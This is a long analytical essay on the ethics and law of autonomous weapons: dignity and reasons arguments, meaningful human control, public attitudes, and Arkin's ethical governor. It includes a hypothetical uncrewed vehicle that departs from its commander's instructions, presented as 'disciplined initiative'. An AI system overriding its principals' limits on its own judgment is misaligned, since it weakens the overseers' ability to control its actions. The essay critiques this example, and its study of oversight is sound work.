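The philosopher Peter Asaro and the lawyer Christof Heyns, who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, made a different objection, that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it should happen. A machine can check whether a sensor reading meets a set of criteria, but it does not understand what a death is, so when it selects a person, no one has weighed that person's life. Even a perfect policy would not meet this objection, because the deliberation is still missing when the machine gets the answer right. A defendant might similarly object to trial by computer even if the verdict was correct.

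Critics reply that ordinary weapons already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. Gunners shell a grid reference without knowing who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that opponents of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a person kills a combatant. They also ask whether the usual concerns apply equally to human-guided long-distance weapons.

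Defenders of the dignity argument can accept the comparison with mines. Sparrow holds that anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. The comparison with artillery is harder for them to answer. They can say that somebody judged this place worth shelling at this moment, and so weighed the likely deaths there as a group. But the officer who launches the loitering munition does something similar over a larger area and a longer time. If that is the only difference, it is one of degree, and the argument would count heavily against a weapon that roams a province for a week but hardly at all against one that searches a single field for five minutes.

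Another reply is that people under attack may care much more about surviving than about whether somebody deliberated. If a machine halves the danger to civilians, an army that insists on human deliberation protects their dignity but kills more of them. Civilians who prefer the machine have not consented to it, because they would rather face neither threat, but their lack of consent does not give the army a reason to choose the deadlier method.

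Enemy soldiers, by contrast, are lawful targets whether a human or a machine decides, so a human decision puts them at no greater risk and might save them if the operator holds fire. The dignity argument is therefore most persuasive where the machine does not improve safety. Amoroso and Tamburrini would apply it more widely. In their model, duties and rights take priority over outcomes wherever they apply, which rules out autonomy in lethal weapons but permits it in some defensive systems that attack only objects. Someone who gives more weight to survival will reject that priority.

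### Acting for the right reasons

According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that deploying an autonomous weapon would be wrong even if it could one day make moral decisions as well as people do, because it could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

They support this with two cases about people. In one, a soldier enlists out of racial hatred and enjoys killing members of the enemy's ethnic group, but obeys every rule and attacks only lawful targets. In the other, a sociopath follows the rules just as faithfully and feels nothing. Many people think it would be wrong for an army to send either of them, though neither breaks the law of war. The machine is like the sociopath. It dives at the gun because a reading matched a profile, and the value of the crew's lives plays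 no part in what it does.

This argument does not depend on how well the weapons perform, so it is a purer objection to autonomy than Sparrow's. It is weaker than it sounds, though, because *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* describes both as arguments that autonomous weapons are *pro tanto* impermissible, meaning that there is a real reason against them which other reasons may outweigh. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a machine's advantage might outweigh the objection if it made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept the awkward consequence that a landmine clever enough to spare civilians would be open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, because only the clever one chooses whom to kill. They would still count it as an improvement in how it treats civilians.

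The most direct reply compares the machine with real soldiers. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that regular troops will probably act for the right reasons but might not, whereas a machine cannot act for the wrong ones. It therefore prefers the machine, and concedes that the argument from reasons favours people only if they are ideal soldiers. Even then, the paper holds, a weapon that preserves human life might be the better choice. Defenders of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can answer that the sociopath has no hatred either, and that they object to the indifference. But most people would probably rather face an indifferent enemy who keeps the rules than a hateful one who might break them.

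Robillard's dilemma from the previous section gives another reply. If the munition is not an agent, it does not need reasons any more than a shell does, and the reasons that count are the officer's. An officer who wants to stop the shelling of a town has a good reason. Defenders of the objection then have to show that this reason does not apply to the particular strike.

### The Red Cross on agency and intent

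In 2018, after a round table with independent experts, the ICRC developed the ethical position that people must retain agency and intent in decisions to kill, injure and destroy. This requires a sufficiently close link between what the person activating the weapon intends and what the specific attack does. It isn't enough that humans built the weapon and switched it on.

The user's uncertainty about where and when the weapon will strike weakens this link, so the remedy is to reduce that uncertainty. The ICRC mentions reliable technology, human supervision with the ability to switch the weapon off, and limits on its tasks, targets, surroundings, range of movement and operating time. Reducing the munition's search area from 100 square kilometres to one, and its operating time from two hours to ten minutes, would tie its strike much more closely to what the officer intended.

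The artillery comparison is a weaker objection to this position than to a strict demand that somebody weigh each individual life. Gunners do not know whom they will hit, but they know roughly where and when, and they intend an effect at that place. The position also still partly applies if the weapon's policy is perfect, because a munition that makes only lawful strikes may still make one that its user did not specifically intend.

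The ICRC's standard is imprecise because it does not specify how close the link must be. The ICRC is firmer about weapons that target people. Concerns about agency, responsibility and dignity are most acute with these weapons, and the ICRC suggests that ethics may rule them out, a conclusion it later included in its treaty proposals. The loitering munition targets a gun, but the gun has a crew, and the ICRC says that the risk to human life may also justify limits on weapons that target objects.

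### Unpredictability and speed

Other objections depend, at least in part, on how the weapon performs. The ICRC warns that complex software, especially software that learns from data, makes autonomous weapons even harder to predict. The officer may be unsure which of six guns the munition will hit, or unsure whether it will hit a gun at all. Only the second uncertainty threatens civilians, and a perfect policy would remove it. This is a doubt about reliability, though a serious one for real weapons, because trained software sometimes learns something other than what its designers intended.

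Speed is a more mixed case. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down short-range rockets. Its operators can in principle override a decision to fire, but they have only a fraction of a second to do so, and in practice the system runs autonomously. That is fairly harmless when the target is a rocket. Sparrow expects the same pressure to spread to other kinds of combat, above all in the air. A weapon that needs human approval will tend to lose to one that doesn't, so once one country removes the requirement, others have a strong incentive to follow. Governments could give up human approval even if all of them would prefer to keep it.

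Better software would not solve this problem, and might make the race more attractive. It might not prevent an accidental war either. Two sides' weapons could each return fire lawfully and still turn a border incident into a battle before anyone could stop them. For this reason, Amoroso and Tamburrini want limits even on some autonomous weapons that kill nobody, such as swarms that could attack an enemy's uninhabited infrastructure.

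### The same mistake across a fleet

Soldiers make different mistakes, but a thousand munitions with the same software may all make the same one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army launches 1,000 munitions and each has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong thing. If the mistakes are independent, about 10 munitions will hit the wrong thing, and the number will exceed 20 in fewer than one in 500 such operations. At the other extreme, where all the munitions succeed or fail together, 99 operations in 100 will have no mistakes, and in the other one all 1,000 munitions will hit the wrong thing.

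The average is 10 mistakes in both cases, so a test that considers only average risk, as Simpson and Müller's does, gives the same result for both. Most people would still regard the second as far more dangerous. It is also harder to detect, since one would expect a long run of perfect operations before the disaster. Similarly, an enemy who finds a decoy that fools one munition can use it to fool all the others.

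Human forces can share errors too. A false intelligence report may send a whole battalion to the wrong village, though someone there may notice the mistake. Engineers who find a software fault can also correct it in every munition at once. Shared errors are no objection to a weapon that makes no errors, but they are a good reason to test weapons in varied conditions and to avoid launching a whole fleet on one untried version of the software.

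### Cheap killing at scale

The danger of cheap mass killing looks like another worry about outcomes that better engineering could relieve. In fact, better engineering makes it worse.

As the commenter on Bogosian's essay noted, autonomous weapons reduce the labour that killing requires. Suppose ten operators each need ten minutes to check and approve a target. Together they can approve 60 attacks an hour, however many munitions they have. Without the approval step, the number of munitions becomes the limit. A group with 5,000 munitions could launch them all in an hour, while the operators would need almost three and a half days to approve that many attacks.

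Suppose the group wants to kill everyone who attended a protest, or the members of an ethnic minority. Software that fails to find its victim 30 per cent of the time would kill 3,500 of the 5,000 intended victims, while software that follows its objective perfectly would kill them all. Arkin's ethical governor would not save them, because the group controls the software and can leave the governor out.

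Those who think the objective matters most can fairly cite this case as support, since a massacre requires a murderous aim. Five thousand strikes on guns in empty fields would not be a massacre. But people have long had murderous aims, and they used to need many helpers, who cost money, might talk and might refuse. Autonomy removes much of that obstacle. The scale argument is therefore about a bad objective combined with autonomy, and how much harm autonomy adds depends heavily on who has the weapons.

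States can already kill thousands of people with a few bomber crews, but bombs also destroy the surroundings and cannot pick out the members of a group. The new danger is that a small number of people could kill selectively. That requires software that recognises individuals, which is harder than recognising artillery. Operators slow the killing only if they check the targets, so one who approves a target every second barely slows it.

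Even with these qualifications, better target descriptions would not answer the argument. Limits on who can acquire such weapons, and how many, would address it more directly.

### Public attitudes in nine countries

Campaigners often say that most people find killer robots repugnant. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how far this is true. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online for the study between late January and early March 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU members: Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Quotas for age, gender and region made each sample resemble the country's adult internet users.

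Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine. The table gives the simple average of the nine country means.

| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-lethal** | Finding supply routes in satellite images: 5.27 | Recommending evacuation routes: 5.15 | Drones that disrupt enemy communications: 5.10 |
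| **Lethal** | Identifying targets for air strikes: 5.05 | Suggesting attack options in combat: 4.92 | Defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention: 4.51 |

Automation made little difference to support for the non-lethal uses. Among the lethal ones, support was about 0.4 points lower for the system that carries out attacks alone than for the one that suggests them. The autonomous lethal system had the least support in every country, but its average was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89, and it reached 5.06 in Taiwan.

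The same people agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with average scores on another seven-point scale ranging from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Yet Germans rated the autonomous lethal system 4.15, which is slightly favourable. The wording may partly explain this, since the question described a defence system and "enemy units" rather than a weapon that hunts people. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled opposition to matter more for an offensive weapon.

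General enthusiasm for AI predicted the ratings better than moral principle did. A one-standard-deviation rise in belief in AI's benefits was associated with 0.74 points more support for the autonomous lethal system, while the same rise in principled opposition was associated with 0.17 points less. These are correlations from a single survey, so they do not show what would change anyone's mind.

The averages may also overstate support somewhat, because people with stronger principled objections were more likely to rate none of the six uses. Many respondents gave no ratings, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". The share who chose it for all six uses ranged from 6.6 per cent in China to 28.5 per cent in France. The sample also left out Ukraine and other active war zones, where people have the most direct experience of such weapons.

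A survey cannot show whether a machine wrongs the person it kills, just as majority support for torture would not make torture right. But public attitudes do bear on one version of the dignity argument, because what counts as respect depends partly on shared custom. Armies must not mutilate enemy corpses, even though a corpse cannot suffer, because people everywhere understand mutilation as contempt. If people saw killing by machine in the same way, that would be a reason against it. The survey shows clear unease about lethal autonomy, but nothing close to the revulsion people feel at the mutilation of the dead.

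## The case that objective and control cannot be judged separately

When the loitering munition dives at a combine harvester, one camp can blame the target description and the other the missing operator. But an officer who knew that the software confuses harvesters with guns could have kept the munition away from farmland at harvest time. That officer's understanding of the weapon would have improved its objective. Some writers conclude from such cases that nobody can judge a weapon's objective without asking what the people behind it know, or judge the human role without asking how the weapon behaves.

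### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the most influential version of this view in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). By then many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but designers and officials had no detailed theory of what that meant. The paper argues that putting a person in the loop is not enough. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has no basis for deciding anything.

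Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow their theory from the debate about free will. According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobe who cannot step outside to rescue somebody fails the first test, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. They treat the weapon and the people around it as one decision process, and adapt both tests to it.

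Tracking requires the system to respond to the "human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", so that it would have behaved differently if the relevant facts or reasons had been different. A good record is not enough to show that a system does this. One program reliably told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it did so by detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A munition that had learned to recognise guns by the churned mud around them would have the same defect, however well it scored in muddy trials.

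Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. This person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the crash happens, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, an officer can be responsible for a strike because of the earlier decision to launch the weapon.

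The same person must understand both what the weapon can do and their own responsibility for its use. Programmers may know that their software works poorly in haze but assume that commanders will allow for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap here, even though nobody means any harm. Robillard would probably answer that each of them is responsible for what they should have known. Even if he is right, the arrangement is dangerous because nobody is in a position to prevent the mistake.

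Tracking is mostly about the objective and whether the weapon perceives well enough to pursue it, while tracing is about people. Neither requires anyone to approve each strike.

### Applying the conditions to the loitering munition

One can test the munition for tracking by changing one fact at a time. It should not dive if the vehicle is a harvester, and it should break off if the gun's crew come out with their hands up or the two governments have just announced a ceasefire. On its own, the munition could respond to the harvester at best, because it has only a target profile, a box, some no-strike zones and a clock. The officer is also part of the system, and could recall the munition when the ceasefire began if the radio link was working. If the enemy jams the link, the system stops tracking the ceasefire even though the munition's objective has not changed.

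To satisfy tracing, the officer must know how often the software errs, how it behaves in haze and what the box contains, and must accept that he or she will answer for any strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who thinks a general would also have to consider whether staff could switch the weapon off in time and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders can do all this without much better training.

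Designers can also make tracking easier by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. The officer can similarly change the search area. At the invented error rate used earlier, the munition makes about 3 false matches in one pass over 300 civilian vehicles. If an officer who knows this moves the search area to a stretch with 10 civilian vehicles, the expected number falls to 0.1, with the same software and still no operator. Those who think the objective matters most can fairly say that the search area is part of the objective, but the officer improved it by understanding the weapon, as tracing requires.

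Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position in an older dispute. Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Another scholar, Roorda, thinks it is enough for commanders to follow NATO's existing targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control something from a distance in space and time, but point out that a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon without ensuring that they do. They side with Asaro and O'Connell about the robots of 2018, which they thought unfit to start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. They leave open whether better weapons, confined to suitable operations, could meet their standard for human control.

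### From control to command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to drop the word "control", which they take to mean that an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. In their view, such oversight defeats the purpose of autonomy because it slows the machine down and depends on a radio link that the enemy can attack. They would instead extend "mission command" to machines. In this practice, which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander states the purpose, limits and desired result, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it.

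Their criticism applies to a demand for live supervision, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never made. Setting intent and limits in advance is better understood as one way of trying to satisfy the tracking condition.

The term comes from Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, who modelled the idea on advance care directives, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would write an "advance control directive" after practising with the system in simulation, slowed down for very fast weapons and sped up for very slow ones. Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging, as there is ample evidence that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and earlier conversations rarely cover what actually happens. Devitt hopes that directives will work better for machines,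 since designers can restrict a machine's functions and it will not depart from what its commander authorised.

In the only worked example that Hepworth and colleagues give, an uncrewed vehicle departs from its commander's instructions while carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through.

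Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and for an evacuation it probably is. But if the munition left its box for similar reasons and hit a bus, the officer's later opinion would not undo the harm to the passengers. The story is fictional and the vehicle attacks nobody in it, so it is weak support for delegating the critical functions.

The proposal drops the requirement that someone be able to watch the machine and stop it. Hepworth and colleagues aim to shape the constraints and preferences that guide the machine rather than predict everything it will do. They keep the commander responsible for the mission, but would secure accountability more through the whole military unit than through one person's ability to understand and override the machine. This makes tracing harder to satisfy, because tracing requires at least one person who knows what the weapon may do.

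In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend a more cautious version of this argument for AI agents in general. They imagine a software secretary that declines meetings for a busy academic. Each refusal is reasonable, but together they cut students off from their supervisor. Approving every refusal would defeat the point of having the secretary, so the academic should state purposes, boundaries and priorities in advance, say when the software must hand a decision back, and then inspect the results and revise the instructions. These steps supplement live oversight. Baum and colleagues expect failures: people may write poor instructions, engineers may not turn them into a form the machine can use, the machine may not comply, or nobody may check the results. They argue that people should not deploy a system they cannot oversee properly.

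Inspection and revision work best when early mistakes do little harm. An academic can apologise to a neglected student, but an army that corrects the next munition's target profile does nothing for the people the last one killed.

### Labels and behaviour

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that labels such as "human in the loop" and "fully autonomous" fail to reflect how systems behave. The same loitering munition may fit either label, depending on the mission. Software that only advises a commander may still influence who is killed, because people under time pressure often accept its recommendations.

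They would require stricter oversight of any military system that meets two criteria. First, it depends on machine learning in a way that brings the technology's typical risks, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings or getting worse after deployment. Second, it uses machine learning to help make or advise on decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it. The table applies these criteria to some examples.

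| System | Depends on machine learning | Contributes to lethal decisions | Stricter oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, which follows radar signals in a simple, predictable way | No | Yes | No |
| Loitering munition with a trained policy, no approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same munition, with an operator approving each strike | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained software that recommends targets to a commander | Yes | Yes | Yes |
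| Trained software that plans supply routes | Yes | No | No |

Adding an operator does not exempt the munition. This is sensible if the operator sees little beyond what the software reports. But the criteria only identify which systems need scrutiny. To decide which systems are acceptable, Simmons-Edler and colleagues want tests in unfamiliar conditions, audits of failures and monitoring after deployment, and they would let technical performance determine how much oversight is enough.

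The criteria that Simmons-Edler and colleagues call "behavior-based" partly concern how engineers built the system. A crude hand-written program that attacks tractors would fall outside the stricter regime, though the ordinary rules for weapons would still apply. They also complain that "meaningful human control" lacks measurable criteria, and make a similar complaint about "appropriate human judgment", the American standard. Yet they say that battlefield command should remain under meaningful human control, and they would forbid AI to decide on nuclear launches regardless of human oversight. So they too seem to think that some decisions are too dangerous to delegate on the basis of good test results.

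### Whether the view only renames the dispute

A sceptic can say that "tracking" is a new name for a good objective and "tracing" a new name for human responsibility. The two can be judged separately even if both are required. A safe car journey requires working brakes and a sober driver, but a mechanic can check the brakes without knowing whether the driver is sober.

The best reply is that objective and control affect each other, as the jammed link and the relocated box show. An operator's contribution depends on what the software gets wrong, and the quality of the search area depends on what the officer knew. But someone who has specified the software, the area and the officer's knowledge can still compare the effect of changing each, so calling the choice a false one goes too far. The more modest claim that neither factor matters more for every weapon in every setting is much easier to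 defend.

Another problem is whose reasons the weapon should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot obey the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands it, so it meets both of their conditions for control. They accept this because they regard control as necessary for a good system but not sufficient. But then a weapon can be fully under control and have a murderous objective, which is what those who stress the objective fear.

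Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, proposes that the system should track good reasons rather than whatever motivates its user. The murderous commander's weapon would then not count as being under meaningful human control. But Veluwenkamp recognises that a good reason may be a reason for everybody, so responding to it does not link the weapon to anyone in particular. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons depend on a person's role. The officer who launches the munition has a duty, which a passer-by does not, to spare the civilians in its path. This restores the link to a person, but somebody must still decide what the officer's role requires, and that is largely a dispute about the objective.

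Even when people agree on the relevant reasons, those reasons may not settle what to do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of an officer facing a mutiny, who could reasonably either negotiate with the mutineers or punish them. The munition could face a similar choice between a gun that is shelling the town from beside a farmhouse and a silent one in an open field. Two good officers might choose differently without either being mistaken. Designers could give each consideration a numerical weight and let the software add them up, but Kozlovski thinks this would impose a precision that the reasons do not have. The software could instead flag such cases and leave the choice to a person. Here a gap in the objective creates a need for human control, though an operator can make the choice only if the link works.

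### Deaths that nobody considers

An officer might understand the munition thoroughly, choose a suitable area, accept responsibility and launch it. An hour later it kills a gun crew whom nobody has thought about individually. Both conditions may be met, but anyone who accepts the dignity argument will say the crew were still wronged.

Defenders of the account can answer that the officer's reasons shaped the attack, even though the officer made no separate decision about this crew. That answer may satisfy the ICRC's demand for a close link between intention and effect if the weapon operates in a small area for a short time, but it will not satisfy Asaro, who wants a decision about each attack.

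Asaro's demand could also be among the reasons that the system must track. If it matters morally that a person considers each killing, a munition that kills without this fails the test, because it does not respond to all the relevant reasons. But then the result of the test depends on whether Asaro is right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people with different moral norms can disagree about whether a given system satisfies tracking. Their conditions can therefore guide an army that has already decided what its weapons must respond to, but the army cannot use them to decide whether to let a machine kill someone whom no person has considered.

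## Whether the law of war can be written as rules a weapon can follow

After an army decides what its weapons must respond to, it still has to express that decision in a form software can apply. The law of war seems a good starting point because it is already written down, though states wrote it for people, who can judge what a word like "excessive" means in a particular case. Anyone who thinks the objective matters most needs a way to express the law, or something at least as strict, faithfully in code.

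### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin has made the best-known attempt at this translation. He proposed the project in 2006, and the US Army Research Office gave him a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM. He set out the design in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. In its conclusion, he called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) then described a prototype of the central component.

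The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. The rest of the system looks for targets. When it proposes to fire, the governor checks the proposal against a list of constraints, then allows, modifies or blocks it.

Each constraint is a logical condition, either a prohibition or an obligation. Most prohibitions come from the law of war, but a few, such as a ban on firing outside the mission area, come from the rules of engagement. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The legal prohibitions apply to every mission, while officers change the mission-specific rules each time. In the prototype, the prohibition on attacking cultural property is true when the system has identified a target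 and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

Let F1 to Fm be the active prohibitions and O1 to On the active obligations. A strike passes only if

not (F1 or F2 or … or Fm) and (O1 or O2 or … or On).

If even one prohibition applies, it therefore blocks the strike, however many obligations favour it. The weapon also does not fire if no prohibition or obligation applies.

The law of war forbids soldiers to attack certain targets but does not order them to attack any, so requiring an obligation before each strike is unusual. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that permission alone is not enough. If every strike needs a positive instruction, investigators can trace it to a rule that somebody wrote and an operator accepted. The requirement also protects anything the rules do not mention, such as a combine harvester, unless the sensors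 misidentify it as a gun.

People write all these rules by hand. Arkin and his co-authors did not recommend neural networks or similar learning methods for any of the ethical components, because an operator could not predict what such software would do. One component may adjust the constraints based on experience, but only between missions, and the operator must see each change before the next launch. An inspector can therefore read the rules and find the one that allowed a bad strike, which is much harder with a trained policy.

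A strike that passes both tests goes to a collateral-damage estimator. This starts with the most effective weapon and searches for a release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that would violate a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected harm. Then it looks up whether that much harm is acceptable for a target of this military necessity, which someone has rated from 1 to 5. If the harm is too great it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon will do, the governor blocks the strike. The prototype used these limits, which its designers call purely hypothetical:

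| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

### One engagement in the simulator

In one of the two published demonstrations, a simulated drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. It finds an enemy convoy inside an approved zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The drone's control software proposes an attack because the researchers set it to attack every enemy it identified. The governor then works as follows.

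1. It turns sensor and map data into statements, such as that the drone has identified the target and that the target is inside the zone.
2. It checks the prohibitions. None is true of an attack on the convoy as such.
3. It checks the obligations. The rule that the drone must engage enemy convoys is true, so the strike passes.
4. It chooses a weapon. In the prototype's invented figures, the GBU-12 is 90 per cent effective against a small convoy and the Hellfire 20 per cent, but the bomb can kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away. The governor rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, which the law protects, or the apartment building, where the harm would be too great.
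5. It finds a position that spares both buildings and permits the bomb, although anyone in the taxi may die.

In the other demonstration, enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The researchers based this scenario on a real gathering of Taliban fighters that American forces decided not to bomb in 2006. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack.

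These demonstrations show that the logic gives the intended answer when its inputs are correct. They are weak evidence of how it would perform on a battlefield, because the simulated drone identified both targets correctly. Arkin and colleagues call it a "major assumption" that a machine can identify targets accurately despite the confusion of war. Their design gives each identification a level of certainty and holds fire when that level is below a threshold, but a wrong identification with a high level of certainty still passes every check.

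The design also assumed a fairly simple kind of war. According to a press report, *Robot warriors to get guide to ethics* (2009), Arkin had in mind a battle zone that civilians have left, where anyone who points a weapon at American troops can count as a target. His figures on soldiers' misconduct came from the counter-insurgency in Iraq, which was a very different kind of war.

### The responsibility advisor

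Somebody must accept the rules before the governor applies them. Another component, the responsibility advisor, checks that the operator has authority and up-to-date training. It then displays the mission's obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, and any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator must acknowledge each one and then type their name to accept responsibility.

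The advisor also manages overrides. An operator can stop a strike at once, but two authorised people would have to agree to permit a strike that the governor has blocked, after reading which prohibitions it violates. The system would then report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that designers might do better to leave out the override that permits blocked strikes, so that the system can err only by not firing.

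An experimenter tested the advisor by posing as an inexperienced user, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test did not show whether operators would read them. This matters because an operator who clicks through every screen without reading has accepted responsibility but not gained the understanding that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires.

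### Distinction depends on what people are doing

Some of the law is easy to write as code. A rule against striking within 500 metres of a hospital's coordinates requires no interpretation beyond locating the munition. A self-propelled gun is military by nature, so a rule can name it. Arkin told Robohub that the logic does not have to be deep because so much of the material is explicit.

Distinction often depends on conduct. Soldiers who surrender gain protection, and civilians lose it only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Arkin's algorithm requires the weapon to treat a target that has surrendered or is wounded as a noncombatant, and to alert friendly forces to take a prisoner. The rule is good, but it can be hard to establish that a target has surrendered. A gun crew who climb out with their hands up are surrendering, while a crew who run may be taking cover, fetching ammunition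 or deserting, and soldiers who are only retreating are still lawful targets. A camera looking down through haze may not show the difference.

A hand-written rule is only as reliable as the software that decides whether its terms apply, and in a modern weapon that software has probably learned to recognise things from examples. An inspector who reads the rule "do not attack anyone who has surrendered" can't tell from it what the camera software will count as surrender.

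Direct participation adds a further problem, because people who agree on every fact may disagree about the rule. A villager who shoots at soldiers is taking a direct part in hostilities, and one who sells bread to a gun crew is not. Lawyers have long argued about cases in between, such as a civilian who drives a lorry of shells to the front. A programmer has to choose an answer, and the code will look equally precise whether or not that answer is right.

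Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a weapon doesn't need an exact translation of the law, because it complies if its own rules are at least as strict. A munition that may attack only self-propelled guns, and only in places with no building within 500 metres, never has to determine which civilians are taking part in hostilities. It will pass up many lawful targets, as soldiers do under strict rules of engagement.

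This is probably the most promising way to make an autonomous weapon lawful, but it has two weaknesses. First, once the enemy learns the rule, it can park its guns beside farmhouses, which will put pressure on commanders to shorten the 500 metres. Second, strict rules about vehicles do not deal with surrender, and every gun has a crew that may try to surrender. A designer could forbid attacks whenever people are visible outside the gun, but this would also spare crews who had stepped out to reload.

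### Proportionality needs an exchange rate

Proportionality is harder still, because it compares two things that have no common unit. Suppose a programmer estimates the expected number of civilian deaths, h, and gives the target a military value, v. The code could permit a strike whenever

h ≤ k × v,

where k is the number of civilian deaths that one unit of military value can justify. The law doesn't supply k. Nor does it say how to measure v. Two conscientious commanders could choose quite different numbers, and neither could show from the text of the law that the other was wrong.

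Arkin's table is an exchange rate of this kind, with words in place of most of the numbers. A weapon that uses it looks up a judgement somebody made before the mission, and that judgement may be crude. At necessity 5, the table allows high collateral damage with no upper limit, although under the law no target is valuable enough to justify unlimited civilian harm. The ratings are also less firm than they look. In the 2009 paper, the necessity of the targets in the demonstration area is "relatively low" at one point and "moderate" at another.

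A fixed rating also goes out of date. Suppose six guns are shelling a town, and the bombardment would end if the enemy lost any four of them. An officer rates each gun at 3 before launching several munitions. Once the munitions have destroyed four guns, the last two are worth much less. The software will still allow medium damage to destroy them until somebody lowers the rating, which nobody can do if the enemy has jammed the link.

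Human commanders have no common unit either, and they also use numbers. Military doctrine includes a "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilian deaths that planners may accept in a strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts it into a measure of how much civilian harm an AI model tolerates. Such figures weaken the claim that nobody can put proportionality into numbers. Still, a machine given only a limit will carry out a strike that falls below it, while a commander can refuse because destroying a particular gun does not justify killing even one family.

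Where no civilians are present, as in Müller's stretch of ocean, h is close to zero and almost any exchange rate k gives the same answer. As h rises, the answer depends more and more on k, a number that someone had to make up.

### What mathematical logic rules out

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) prove in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that even clear rules and complete information do not guarantee the right decision. They work up to the proof through four versions of the trolley problem, in which somebody must decide whether to intervene as a runaway trolley heads towards people.

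In the first version there are people on both tracks, so no choice is good. In the second, a guard shoots a notorious villain to stop her switching the trolley towards some workers, not knowing that she has just changed her mind. In the third she pulls the lever, but rust has jammed it, so the shot injures her for nothing. A human guard would do no better than a robot in any of these cases.

The fourth version concerns only computers. The villain, who says she has reformed, has written new control software for the switch and hands over the source code. A robot must release her if the software can never send a trolley at the workers, and detain her if it can. The code determines which action is right, but no program can give the correct answer for every piece of software she might have written.

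The proof relies on Alan Turing's halting problem. No program can determine, for every program B and input y, whether B will eventually stop when it runs on y. A perfect checker could always determine whether any input would make a piece of software divert the trolley. But for any B and y, someone could write switch software that, given an input of length n, runs B on y for n steps and diverts the trolley only if B has stopped by then. Some input will make this software divert the trolley if and only if B eventually stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The switch software always finishes quickly, so the robot couldn't check all code perfectly even if the code were guaranteed to be efficient.

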